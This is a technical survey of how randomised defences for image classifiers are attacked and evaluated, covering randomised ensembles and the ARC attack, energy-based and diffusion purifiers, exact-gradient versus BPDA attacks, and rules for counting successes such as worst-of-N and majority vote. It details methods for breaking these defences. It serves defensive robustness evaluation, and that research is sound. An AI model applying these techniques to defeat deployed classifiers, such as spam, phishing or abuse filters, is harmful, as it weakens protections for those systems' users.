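*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already noted that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also proved that finding the best attack is NP-hard when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data, even if every classifier is linear. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can solve every case.

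*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) presented a two-network ensemble that seemed to beat adversarial training. The first network is adversarially trained, and the second is trained on adversarial examples made against the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this apparent gain came from the attack used to test the ensemble.

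They began with linear classifiers that choose between two labels. If classifier $i$ has weights $w_i$ and the defence picks it with probability $\alpha_i$, the gradient of the average loss for true label $y=\pm1$ is

$$g=-y\sum_i\alpha_i\lambda_iw_i,\qquad 0<\lambda_i<1$$

An attack on a single linear classifier with weights $\sum_i\alpha_i\lambda_iw_i$ would take exactly the same step. That classifier may be very different from every network in the ensemble, so the attacker can end up fooling a classifier that isn't in the ensemble. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that such an attack can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists within the budget.

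For instance, suppose one classifier errs if the attacker moves the input 0.8 to the right, and another errs if the attacker moves it 0.8 upwards. The attacker can move the input up to 1 in any direction, so moving it straight right or straight up fools one of the two. With weights of length one and logistic loss, the average loss is highest when the input moves diagonally, but this moves it only 0.71 right and 0.71 up, which fools neither.

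Their alternative is called ARC, for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. It visits the networks one at a time, starting with the one the defence picks most often. It approximates each network by a linear function, finds the nearest decision boundary, and adjusts the current perturbation to push the image across it. It keeps the adjustment only if the ensemble's actual expected accuracy does not rise. ARC takes only a small step at each visit and cycles through the ensemble many times. For linear two-label classifiers, it provably finds an adversarial example if one exists and every classifier labels the original image correctly.

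On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept 45.66% accuracy. The two-network ensemble appeared to keep 61.10% under PGD on the average loss, but it kept only 40.71% under ARC. With all five network designs and on all four datasets tested, the ensemble likewise looked more robust than the single network under PGD but less robust under ARC.

Random restarts did not improve PGD. With ten restarts, choosing the result with the highest average loss each time, the ensemble's accuracy was 62.95%, slightly higher than without restarts. The attack was slightly worse even though it scored better on the attacker's objective, as with δ = 0.2 and δ = 1.

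Averaging logits instead of losses might have narrowed the gap. A footnote in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* recommends this because it works better, which agrees with the later results on random transformations. Dbouk and Shanbhag attack the average loss in their main comparison, so that comparison doesn't show how well averaging logits would have worked.

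Their most striking case is an ensemble of three networks from DVERGE, a method that trains networks to have different weaknesses. Most images had a single perturbation that fooled at least two of the three networks. This was true even though each network stayed about 87% accurate on adversarial examples made for the others, which would suggest that different draws need different perturbations. PGD on the average loss left the ensemble's accuracy at 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%. The finding follows from ARC's result, because accuracy could not have fallen below 67% if each perturbation had fooled only one network.

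Randomised ensembles may still have some use. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives conditions under which they can help and proposes a training method, BARRE, based on those conditions. It reports that BARRE performs well against strong attacks, but that the trained ensembles are considerably less robust than its theory allows.

### Measuring how much the draws share

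In their work on DIGN, the noise defence with small added modules, Ye and colleagues define a ratio that describes how far a single perturbation can serve all draws. Let $g_r$ be the gradient for draw $r$, and let $\|\cdot\|_1$ be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. With a limit of ε on each pixel value, one shared perturbation can raise the average loss by about $\varepsilon\|\mathbb{E}_r[g_r]\|_1$. An attacker who could choose a new perturbation for every draw would gain about $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_r\|g_r\|_1$. The ratio is therefore

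$$\rho=\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_r[g_r]\|_1}{\mathbb{E}_r\|g_r\|_1}$$

The ratio is 1 when a shared perturbation loses nothing and 0 when the gradients cancel completely. In the 60/40 example it is 0.2 at δ = 0 and 0 at δ = 0.2, even though δ = 1 fools most draws. A low ratio describes only the gradients at one point, so it does not rule out a good shared perturbation further away.

Gradients at right angles need not conflict. If the gradient points right on half the draws and up on the other half, ρ is 1, because a limit on each value separately lets the attacker move the full distance in both directions. This weakens one of DiffHammer's illustrations, in which Wang and colleagues simulated a class with two clusters, like two breeds of dog, where the gradient was horizontal on some draws and vertical on others. Under a limit on total distance, moving further in one direction leaves less distance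 for the other, but this isn't true under the per-pixel limit used in most of their tests.

Ye and colleagues did not report ρ for their own defence. Without the filter, the cosine between gradients from different draws averaged close to zero, and its absolute value averaged 0.020. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions would give an average absolute value of about 0.014. Two directly opposed groups in a 60/40 split would also have a low average cosine, 0.04, but an average absolute value of 1. The gradients of this defence were therefore scattered in all directions, with no sign of opposed groups.

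If single gradients and their average are spread over the pixels in a similar way, these cosines imply a ratio of about 0.03. Measuring this ratio directly would take many draws, because noise left in the average increases the sum of absolute values. With 32 draws, the estimate would be about 0.18, six times too high. Selecting draws would probably do little against such a defence, because no large group of them shares a common direction.

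## Energy-based purification: when exact gradients are uninformative

An exact gradient can also mislead an attacker because it contains no information about the purifier. One example is a 2020 defence that cleans images with an energy-based model. In its original test, it kept 54.90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2026, an attack with exact gradients reduced the robust accuracy of a retrained version to 6.08%. The same attack gains nothing on the original version, whose true robustness is still unknown.

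### Cleaning an image with an energy function

An energy-based model is a network that takes an image $x$ and returns a single number, the energy $U(x)$. Training makes the energy low for images that resemble the training photographs and high for others. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, used such a model to clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The purifier repeats this update, called a Langevin step:

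$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x_k)+\eta z_k$$

The gradient $\nabla U$ points towards higher energy, so subtracting it makes the image more typical of the training data. The last term adds new Gaussian noise $z_k$. Hill and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.01 and ran 1,500 steps, which takes about 4.6 million random numbers for one CIFAR-10 image. On its own, that noise would build up to a standard deviation of $0.01\times\sqrt{1500}\approx0.39$, at least six times the largest change an attacker can make at a budget of 8/255. The energy term keeps the image recognisable despite the noise. A long run is meant to erase the attacker's small changes well before it erases the subject.

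Hill and colleagues attacked the defence with BPDA, using the identity as the substitute for the purifier in the backward pass. The attack used 50 steps, 15 draws per step and five restarts. To approximate the expected classifier, they scored each image on the classifier's average output over 150 draws. Accuracy was 84.12% without an attack and 54.90% under attack. They argued that BPDA fails because the purifier's dynamics are chaotic, so small differences between images grow during purification. They also warned that differentiating through the purifier, which requires second derivatives, might obscure the gradient.

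### Why the exact gradient ignores the purifier

DiffPure's network outputs an estimate of the noise, and the attacker differentiates that output once. A Langevin step already contains a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate the energy a second time:

$$\frac{\partial x_{k+1}}{\partial x_k}=I-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2U(x_k)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2U$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the pull on the image changes when the image changes. Its effect in a single step is tiny, but the chain rule multiplies together the matrices from all 1,500 steps. A factor of 0.999 per step shrinks a change to 22% of its original size by the end, and a factor of 1.001 makes it 4.5 times as large.

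The energy network has no such curvature. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019) describes its design, which uses only convolutions and leaky ReLU functions. A convolution is linear. A leaky ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at zero. A network built from these parts is therefore piecewise linear. The energy has a constant slope on each piece, so its second derivative is zero except at the bends between pieces, where an image almost never lands.

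Each step's derivative is therefore the identity, and so is the product of all 1,500. If $L$ is the classifier's loss, then

$$\nabla_{x_0}L(x_{1500})=\nabla_xL(x)\big|_{x=x_{1500}}$$

This is the BPDA gradient, so an attacker who differentiates through every step gets the same gradient as one who skips the purifier on the backward pass. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* also notes that the two attacks are equivalent for leaky ReLU.

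The derivative is correct, but it describes only changes too small to cross a bend. Suppose the image is a single number $x$ and the energy is proportional to $|x|$, so that each step moves $x$ by 0.1 towards zero. Ignoring the noise, ten steps take 0.73 to −0.07 and 0.75 to −0.05. The input and output both change by 0.02, which agrees with a derivative of 1. But ten steps also take 0.93 to −0.07, so moving the input from 0.73 to 0.93 has no effect on the output. As a function of the starting point, the output is a sawtooth that rises with slope 1 and repeatedly drops back. An attacker who relies on the slope uses the perturbation budget on changes that the purifier removes.

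The sawtooth also qualifies the explanation based on chaos. In the original model, if two images receive the same noise and stay on the same linear pieces throughout, the distance between them does not change. Their difference can grow only through crossing bends, and the gradient cannot capture those crossings.

Averaging over draws does not help either. For a fixed draw, the loss jumps whenever a small change to the starting image moves a later step across a bend. EOT relies on swapping the gradient and the expectation, and these jumps make the swap invalid, as they do for a defence that outputs only 0 or 1. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty in *SmoothHess*, a paper on explaining what networks do. Averaging a ReLU network's second derivative over Gaussian noise still gives zero, but they generally get a nonzero result by averaging the network's output over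 the noise first and then differentiating twice.

### A retrained model with smooth bends

Hill later co-wrote the MEFA study, which trained a new energy model with the same structure but a smooth activation function:

$$(1-a)x+a\sqrt{x^2+e^2}-ae,\qquad a=0.49,\quad e=0.01$$

Its slope rises from about 0.02 for very negative inputs to about 1 for very positive ones. Almost all of the change happens close to zero, where the second derivative reaches $a/e=49$. At an input of 0.1, the second derivative has fallen to about 0.05. Replacing each sharp bend with a narrow curve is enough to give the purifier an informative derivative.

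The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The MEFA study used the same images, attack length and scoring rule as in its DiffPure test. The 54.90% figure comes from the original test.

| Energy model | Gradient | Fixed step size | Adaptive step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, leaky ReLU | BPDA, same as exact | 54.90% | 53.50% |
| Retrained, smooth | BPDA | 49.80% | 55.10% |
| Retrained, smooth | Exact | 6.08% | 6.08% |

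The two fixed-step results on the smooth model are directly comparable because the defence, images and attack settings were the same. Replacing the BPDA gradient with the exact one lowered accuracy by about 44 points. Under a limit of 0.5 on the ℓ2 norm, accuracy was 73.13% with BPDA and 41.76% with exact gradients.

Evaluators still use BPDA on new purifiers. *PurSAMERE* (2026) acknowledges that BPDA gives an approximate gradient, and so runs up to 200 attack steps. More steps can compensate for small or noisy progress, but not for a gradient computed without accounting for what the purifier does. On the smooth energy model, 100 steps of BPDA missed most of the adversarial examples that exact gradients found.

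The missing second derivative explains the original model's weak gradients better than the MEFA study's second explanation, which is that leaky ReLUs shrink them. A leaky ReLU multiplies the gradient of a negative input by 0.05, so five such layers could shrink it to about three ten-millionths of its size. But the smooth model was easier to attack, even though its slope for very negative inputs is 0.02, which would shrink the gradient even more. PGD also uses only the signs of the gradient, so uniform shrinkage would not affect it unless the numbers became too small for the computer to represent.

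### Which defence fell to 6.08%

The 6.08% comes from a changed version of the defence by Hill and colleagues, whose model has different weights and a different slope for negative inputs, as well as smooth bends. The original model still scored 53.50% when the MEFA study retested it. In its main text, however, the study compares the 6.08% with the original 54.90% and describes the result as the first full-gradient evaluation of the defence by Hill and colleagues.

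That 53.50% came from BPDA with 20 draws per step and adaptive step sizes, so the closest comparison on the smooth model is the 55.10% under the same attack, not the 49.80% with fixed steps. Since BPDA and exact differentiation coincide on the original model, an exact-gradient attack with those settings should also give 53.50%. An evaluator who required only exact gradients would therefore have passed this defence.

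The original model's robust accuracy may be far below 53.50%. The two models have the same structure and do about equally well under the adaptive BPDA attack, yet the smooth one's robust accuracy turned out to be at most 6.08%. A sharp bend in the activation seems unlikely to protect a classifier when a curve about a hundredth of a unit wide does not. Still, the two models were trained separately, and similar scores under a weak attack don't prove similar weaknesses. The MEFA study lists defences with non-smooth activations as future work.

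### Memory and time

Computing exact gradients through all 1,500 steps of the smooth model requires checkpointing. The stored images and noise for a whole run take only about 37 megabytes at standard precision.

The computing time is harder to reduce. With 100 attack steps and 20 draws per step, the attack runs three million Langevin steps per image, not counting the steps repeated for checkpointing. One experiment on 510 images took four and a half days, or about 13 minutes per image, half the time DiffPure needed on the same hardware. Scoring a finished adversarial image over repeated draws took 27 seconds.

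On the original model, the attacker can skip the backward pass through the purifier because that pass would return the gradient unchanged, but the attacker still needs the forward runs.

### Testing the original model

The easiest missing test is to run the adversarial images made against the smooth model through the original purifier. The MEFA study saved its adversarial images for later scoring but does not report this transfer test. At 27 seconds per image, all 510 would take less than four hours. If accuracy dropped far below 53.50%, the original defence would be weaker than its published score suggests. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because the images might depend on details of the smooth model's weights.

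Attacks that use no gradients avoid the second-derivative problem. *CLIPure* (2025) illustrates both their value and their limits. The defence cleans an image's embedding (the list of numbers that the image-and-text network CLIP computes from it) by repeatedly moving it towards higher likelihood. A later correction to the paper reports that its attack code had left out second derivatives and so overstated robustness. The correction used Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that raise the loss. At a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced one version of the defence to 3.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

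The other version, which uses a diffusion model, kept 74.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack but fell to 0.1% under BPDA. The paper still prints an older result of 94.6% under BPDA, which the correction contradicts. A gradient-free attack can thus expose a false claim of robustness, but a defence that survives one may still be weak. Randomness may partly explain the higher accuracy under Square Attack, since it hampers attacks that rely on queries.

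The correction's explanation is also incomplete. If the code had only left out the second derivatives, the derivative of each cleaning step would have been the identity, and the attack would have been BPDA. Since BPDA breaks the defence, something else in the code probably cut off the gradient.

The energy-based purifier is also random and slow. Square Attack often makes 5,000 queries per image. If each query took the 27 seconds that scoring takes, one image would need about 37 hours. Using fewer draws per query would save time but make the outputs noisier.

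A third approach leaves the defence unchanged. The attacker runs the original purifier forwards, with its trained weights, and replaces each leaky ReLU with a smooth function only when computing derivatives. Setting $a=0.475$ in the formula above would match the original slopes of 0.05 and 1. This is BPDA with a much better substitute than the identity.

Attacks on explanation maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a network's answer, already work this way. Many of these maps are gradients, so attacking them also requires a second derivative. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) smooths the ReLU's gradient only in the backward pass, because the second derivative would otherwise be zero. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) replaces ReLU with a smooth function called softplus while searching for the altered image, then tests the result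 on the original network. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes another such attack, whose images worked against the original ReLU network.

The attacker has to choose how much to smooth. A very narrow curve gives almost no second derivative at most inputs, while a wide one describes a different purifier. Another option is to smooth the energy as a whole, using the result that Torop and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Let $\bar U$ be the energy averaged over Gaussian noise $\delta$ with standard deviation $s$, and let $g$ be the gradient arriving from later steps. The product that the attacker needs is then

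$$\nabla^2\bar U(x)\,g=\frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\delta\,\big(\nabla U(x+\delta)\cdot g\big)\right]$$

The right-hand side contains only first derivatives, so the attacker can estimate it with the original network. This would take a lot of compute, because each of the 1,500 steps would need several extra gradients, and the estimation errors could build up along the chain. The smooth activation is therefore more practical for a first test.

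## How to count a success when the defence's answer is random

A randomised defence may label the same altered image correctly on most draws and wrongly on the rest, so evaluators need a rule for deciding when an image counts as broken. A deterministic classifier needs no such rule because it always gives the same image the same label. The choice of rule makes little difference for the smooth energy-based purifier. On the same adversarial images, its robust accuracy is 6.08% when the classifier's output is averaged over 50 draws and 7.84% on a single draw. For other purifiers, the choice of rule can change the score by more than 20 points.

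### Five counting rules

Suppose an evaluator runs an image $x$ with true label $y$ through the defence $N$ times. Let $\hat y_i$ be the label on draw $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if that label is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $f_k(x,r)$ be the output for class $k$ with random numbers $r$. The notation $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A defence's robust accuracy is the mean score over all test images. The last column gives the expected score, with $N=10$, of an image that the defence misclassifies on 20% of draws.

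| Rule | Score for one image | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | $c_1$ | 80% |
| Average over draws | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i$ | 80% |
| Worst-of-N | $\min_i c_i$ | 11% |
| Majority vote | $\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{mode}(\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_N)=y]$ | 99.4% |
| Expected classifier | $\mathbf{1}[\arg\max_k \mathbb{E}_r f_k(x,r)=y]$ | 100% |

The 11% is $0.8^{10}$, the chance that all ten draws are correct. The 99.4% holds if every error gives the same wrong label and a five-five tie counts in the defence's favour. If ties counted against the defence, the figure would be 96.7%.

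The 100% holds if the expected classifier chooses the most frequent label, so that on each draw $f_k$ is 1 for the label the defence gives and 0 for the others. Averaging logits instead can reverse the result. If the true class's logit leads by 1 on 80% of draws and trails by 6 on the other 20%, its average lead is $0.8-1.2=-0.4$, and the expected classifier gets the image wrong even though 80% of draws are correct.

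Testing each image with one random draw gives the same expected accuracy as averaging over many draws, so a one-draw test is a noisy measurement of average robustness. Kassis and colleagues call such tests statistically invalid, which is too harsh for a large test set. With 512 images, the random draws add a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. Small test sets are much less reliable. In three trials on the same 60 images, *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* measured DiffPure's accuracy at 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with one draw per image. With 50 draws per image, the results ranged from 55.00% to 58.33%.

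The average also hides how the errors are spread. Suppose one defence labels every image correctly on 80% of draws, and another always gets four fifths of the images right and always gets the rest wrong. Both score 80% on average, but the first scores 11% under worst-of-10 and 99% under a ten-draw majority, while the second scores 80% under every rule. This is a better objection to the average than Kassis and colleagues' claim that a few fragile images can dominate it, since each image has the same small weight.

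### Attackers who resubmit

Worst-of-N suits an attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success. Lucas and colleagues call randomised defences' weakness to repeated attempts the *Nag Factor*, a term from research on children who nag their parents until they give in. The attacker submits the same image each time and needs to see only the label. The defence classifies the image correctly on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$, where $p$ is the chance that a single draw is correct.

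They compared randomised smoothing with a version that uses the same noise for every prediction. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, divided the labels into groups of $n$, and treated each group's majority as one prediction. The fixed-noise version gives the same answer on every try, so its accuracy stayed level as the number of tries rose. Randomised smoothing's accuracy fell below that level for every group size they tested, including the 100 copies per vote that the original smoothing defence used.

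Lucas and colleagues say that fixed noise is guaranteed to do at least as well as fresh noise against repeated tries. This is true on average over the choice of noise, since a fixed draw is correct with probability $p$, while $N$ fresh draws are all correct with probability $p^N \le p$. It can fail for a particular image, because the fixed draw may cause a misclassification, which then happens on every try.

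Fixing the noise also makes the defence easier to attack with gradients. When Lucas and colleagues fixed DiffPure's noise, its accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD fell from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%, and using three restored the original accuracy. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from denoising rather than randomness.

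*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion by giving the attacker the exact random numbers the defence would use. A purifier that adds noise only at the start lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. Another purifier that also adds noise during denoising kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew the later noise as well.

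The two studies may have fixed different sources of randomness. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but DiffPure also adds noise at every denoising step. If they fixed only the initial noise, their "deterministic" version was still random, which could explain the 67%. Their attack was also weak by later standards, since newer attacks leave ordinary DiffPure with less than 50%. A fixed seed stops an attacker from gaining by resubmitting the same image, but Liu and colleagues' result suggests that a purifier may have little robustness left against an attacker who learns the seed.

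### Estimating the risk from a limited number of draws

An evaluator may want to know how an image would fare against $M$ tries after testing only $N$ draws. Wang and colleagues prove in the DiffHammer paper that an unbiased estimate of $p^M$ exists only if $N\ge M$. The expected value of anything computed from $N$ draws is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $N$, so it cannot equal $p^M$ for every $p$ when $M>N$.

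With enough draws, and $n$ errors among them, the best unbiased estimate is

$$\binom{N-M}{n}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}$$

This is the chance that $M$ draws picked at random from the $N$ contain no errors. With two errors in ten draws, the estimated chance of no errors in five draws is $10/45$, or about 22%. When $N=M$, the estimate is 1 if there were no errors and 0 otherwise, which is the worst-of-N rule.

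A more obvious method is to estimate $p$ by the share of correct draws and raise it to the power $M$. The theorem shows that this overstates robustness on average when $N\le M$. The same is true for any finite number of draws, because $p^M$ curves upwards as a function of $p$, although the bias shrinks as $N$ grows. For the image with $p=0.8$ and ten tries, the true value of $p^M$ is 11%, while the average estimate is 80% from one draw, 24% from ten and 13% from 50.

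Wang and colleagues illustrate the bias with DiffPure. They say that one-draw testing overestimates its robustness against ten tries by 17.9 points, but they print 41.7% as the one-draw estimate and 59.6% as the true value. An overestimate must be higher than the true value, so at least one figure or label must be wrong. Swapping the figures would fix the order, but they still wouldn't match the main results table, which lists DiffPure at 42.54% on average and 22.66% under worst-of-10. The table's figures, which differ by about 20 points, are a safer illustration.

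They give logging in as an example of a task where one success is enough, and mention laboratories whose face-recognition locks allow five attempts. In their experiment on five tries, estimates from one draw badly understated the risk, those from two were unstable, and those from about five were reliable. A lock is harder to attack, however, because the system has to mistake the attacker for someone who is allowed in. The published worst-of-10 scores count any wrong label, so they overstate the danger to a lock.

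### Voting over several draws

Kassis and colleagues argue that a limit on attempts is unrealistic for filters against spam, phishing or child abuse images, because such filters often keep no record of earlier submissions. If $p$ is below 1, $p^N$ approaches zero as the attacker keeps trying. They therefore propose that the defence itself should purify each image several times and return the most common label.

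In tests with ten draws, DiffPure scored 17.19% under worst-of-10 and 39.45% under majority vote, and GDMP scored 7.03% and 16.8%. A graphics card can purify the copies together, so voting over ten copies takes much less than ten times as long as purifying one. On an A100 card, purification took 5.29 seconds for one copy, 6.54 seconds for ten and 26.53 seconds for 128.

The majority-vote scores apply only to a system that takes a majority vote. If the deployed version of DiffPure purifies each image once, you can infer little from the 39.45% about how often an attack on it will succeed.

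Voting also leaves some randomness in the answer. A ten-draw vote on an image with $p=0.8$ fails about 0.6% of the time, so an attacker who submits the image 100 times has a 47% chance of at least one success. With 128 draws per vote on the same image, each vote's chance of failing is below one in a trillion. But a 128-draw vote still fails about 11% of the time on an image closer to the boundary, with $p=0.55$. Resubmission reduced the accuracy of randomised smoothing with 100 copies per vote for the same reason.

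### The expected classifier

In *Stochastic Security*, Hill and colleagues treat the expected classifier, which averages the logits over every possible random draw, as the true defence. A finite number of draws only estimates its answer. An attack succeeds if it changes the expected classifier's answer. A wrong estimate caused by an unlucky set of draws does not count, because it reflects the defender's limited computing power more than any effect of the perturbation.

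They found many images whose label varied when they averaged about ten draws but was consistently correct with about 150. Suppose the true class's average lead over its nearest rival is 0.2 times the standard deviation of that lead on a single draw. If the averaged leads are roughly normally distributed, the label is wrong 42% of the time with one draw, 26% with ten and 0.7% with 150.

Hill and colleagues tested in two stages because using 150 draws at every attack step would have taken too much computation. At each step, they used 15 draws for the gradient and for a preliminary label. If that label was wrong, they classified the same image again with 150 draws, and counted the attack as a success only if the second label was also wrong. They also used 150 draws to classify the unattacked images.

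The second stage matters because an attack tests the image many times. In the example above, the 15-draw label would almost always be wrong at least once in 50 steps, even if the attack had no effect. Requiring the 150-draw label to be wrong as well reduces the chance of a false success to about 8%. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that chance may still explain some successes in attacks that ran for hundreds of steps.

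### Stopping at the first lucky draw

Many attack programs, such as AutoAttack, stop at the first error, but a randomised defence can make an error by chance alone. If the defence is correct on 99% of random draws and the attack does nothing, testing once at each of 100 steps still gives a 63% chance of at least one error. Testing ten times per step makes an error almost certain.

If the program records the image as broken, this error makes the defence look less robust than it is. If the evaluator instead saves the image and tests it again, the defence can look more robust than it is, because the attack stopped before finding a strong perturbation. Stopping too early is one reason AutoAttack did so badly against random transformations.

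Kassis and colleagues' attacks ran for up to 100 steps and stopped once they succeeded. Under their worst-of-10 rule, an attack succeeded if any of ten draws at any step produced an error, so an image had to survive about 1,000 draws to count as robust. This is a fair test if the attacker can make that many queries, but it is harsher than ten tries with one finished image. The difference affects how their results with different numbers of draws should be read.

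| Draws tested at each step | DiffPure, worst-of-N | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst-of-N | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

The worst-of-N scores barely changed between 10 and 128 draws, possibly because most images with a realistic chance of an error had already failed at an earlier step. The majority scores rose, even though the attacker also averaged the gradient over 128 draws instead of 10. Kassis and colleagues credit the larger vote with making the defence more robust. Part of the gain probably arises because a larger vote is less likely to go wrong by chance, and the attacker gets up to 100 successive votes.

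DiffHammer has a related problem. Its published algorithm tests ten new draws at each step and returns the lowest accuracy from any step, which favours steps with unlucky draws. If an image is classified correctly on 80% of draws at every step, the lowest accuracy over 150 steps is typically about 40%. Wang and colleagues argue that using new draws for every test prevents information from leaking from the attack into the test, but this is true only of each step separately.

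The MEFA study separates the attack from the scoring so that a lucky random draw during the attack doesn't decide whether an image counts as broken. The attack runs to the end and saves one image, either the final one or the one with the highest loss. A lucky draw can still influence which image is saved. The evaluator then sends the saved image through the defence 50 more times with new random numbers and averages the logits. The evaluator can also score the saved images under a different rule without repeating the attack.

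### Why 50 draws raised some scores and lowered others

Rescoring with more draws does not consistently favour the attack or the defence. The table gives the MEFA study's CIFAR-10 accuracies for the same saved images scored with one draw and with 50. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5.

| Defence | Attack | One draw | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | None | 88.82% | 93.33% |
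| DiffPure | BPDA, ℓ∞ | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| DiffPure | Exact gradients, ℓ2 | 70.00% | 77.65% |
| DiffPure | Exact gradients, ℓ∞ | 43.53% | 41.76% |
| A separate discrete-step diffusion purifier | Exact gradients, ℓ∞ | 41.56% | 35.48% |
| Smooth energy-based model | Exact gradients, ℓ∞ | 8.43% | 6.08% |

Averaging over many draws favours the more common answer. An image that is correct on 80% of draws becomes almost always correct, and one that is correct on 20% becomes almost always wrong. If 70% of the test images are of the first kind and 30% of the second, accuracy rises from 62% with one draw to 70% with many. If the proportions are reversed, it falls from 38% to 30%. More draws therefore raise accuracy under weak attacks, which leave most images correct on most draws, and lower it under strong attacks. The rule is only approximate here because the study averages logits, which gives more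 weight to confident answers.

The same effect widens the gap between attacks. On DiffPure, the MEFA attack beat DiffAttack by about 10 points with one draw (45.69% against 55.49%) and by about 19 with 50 draws (42.75% against 61.57%). Both comparisons used the same images and perturbations, so the counting rule alone nearly doubled the gap.

### Clean images need the same rule

Worst-of-N lowers accuracy even without an attack. Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure labelled unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly on 90.98% of draws, but labelled only 76.56% of the images correctly on all ten draws. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 53.18% and 26.52%. If every CIFAR-10 image had had the same 90.98% chance of a correct label on each draw, only 39% would have been labelled correctly on all ten, so the errors were concentrated in certain images.

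The drop in accuracy caused by the attack is therefore the difference between the scores before and after it, both counted under the same rule. DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.98% to 42.54%, a drop of 48 points, and its worst-of-10 accuracy from 76.56% to 22.66%, a drop of 54 points. Comparing the 90.98% with the 22.66% would give a drop of 68 points, but 14 of those come from switching from average to worst-of-10 accuracy.

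Kassis and colleagues compare DiffPure's one-draw accuracy without an attack, 89.06%, with its worst-of-10 accuracy under attack, 17.19%. They explain that an ordinary user submits an image once, while an attacker can retry. Both numbers therefore matter to the system's operator, but the difference between them combines the effect of the perturbation with the effect of repeated tries.

### Matching the rule to the system

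The appropriate rule depends on how the system reaches its answer and how often an attacker can ask for one.

| System | Rule |
|---|---|
| Labels each image once, and the attacker cannot resubmit | Average over draws, or one draw on a large test set |
| Allows a fixed number of attempts, such as five at a lock | Worst-of-N, with N equal to that number |
| Allows unlimited attempts | Worst-of-N for several large values of N |
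| Returns the most common label over K draws | Majority vote with the same K |
| Averages enough outputs to give a stable answer | Expected classifier, averaging the same kind of output |

Some systems need two rules at once. If a spam filter votes over ten random draws but accepts unlimited submissions, the test should repeat the ten-draw vote and count the attack as a success if any of those votes returns the wrong label. A 50-draw average would make the filter look safer than it is on any image that usually, but not always, gets the right label.

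The expected classifier is also useful for comparing attacks in research, because it removes most of the luck from the result. It is less informative about a deployed system that uses only one draw. If such a system misclassifies an image 20% of the time, the image may count as fully robust under this rule, although an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

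## How evaluators check that a randomised defence was fairly tested

When a randomised defence survives an attack, the evaluator must check whether the attack was strong enough for the result to mean much. Many of the checks come from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues and the 2020 case studies by Tramèr and colleagues. Evaluators can sensibly start with quick checks that show whether the attack works at all, and leave long runs with many random draws until later. Each check can expose one way in which the attack might have failed, but none can prove that the defence is robust.

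### The claim and the sample

The evaluator first writes down what the defence claims: the limit on the perturbation, what the attacker knows about the random numbers, and the rule for counting a success. Next comes the number of images. If the defence labels a share $a$ of $n$ randomly chosen images correctly under attack, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 40% accuracy, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points for 256 images, 2.2 points for 512 and 0.5 points for 10,000. With 256 images, accuracy on the whole test set could easily be 6 points higher or lower than the measured figure. Papers often report a smaller margin, calculated by repeating the attack on the same images. Repetition averages out the random draws but doesn't reduce the error from which images are in the sample.

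Running two attacks on the same images makes them easier to compare, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose that, out of 256 images, the first attack breaks 18 that the second misses, and the second breaks 6 that the first misses. The first attack's success rate is then 4.7 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1.9 points. If the attacks used separate samples, the standard error would be about 4.3 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

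### Whether the attack works at all

An attack should succeed more often as the perturbation budget grows. With a budget of half the pixel scale, the attacker can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10% under the strongest attack. With the full scale, the attacker can swap in a picture of something else, and accuracy should fall to about zero. If measured accuracy levels off well above these values, the attack is missing adversarial examples that certainly exist. A few dozen images are enough for this check. Passing it is only weak evidence that the attack works at small budgets, because a poor gradient may be good enough at a huge budget but useless at 8/255.

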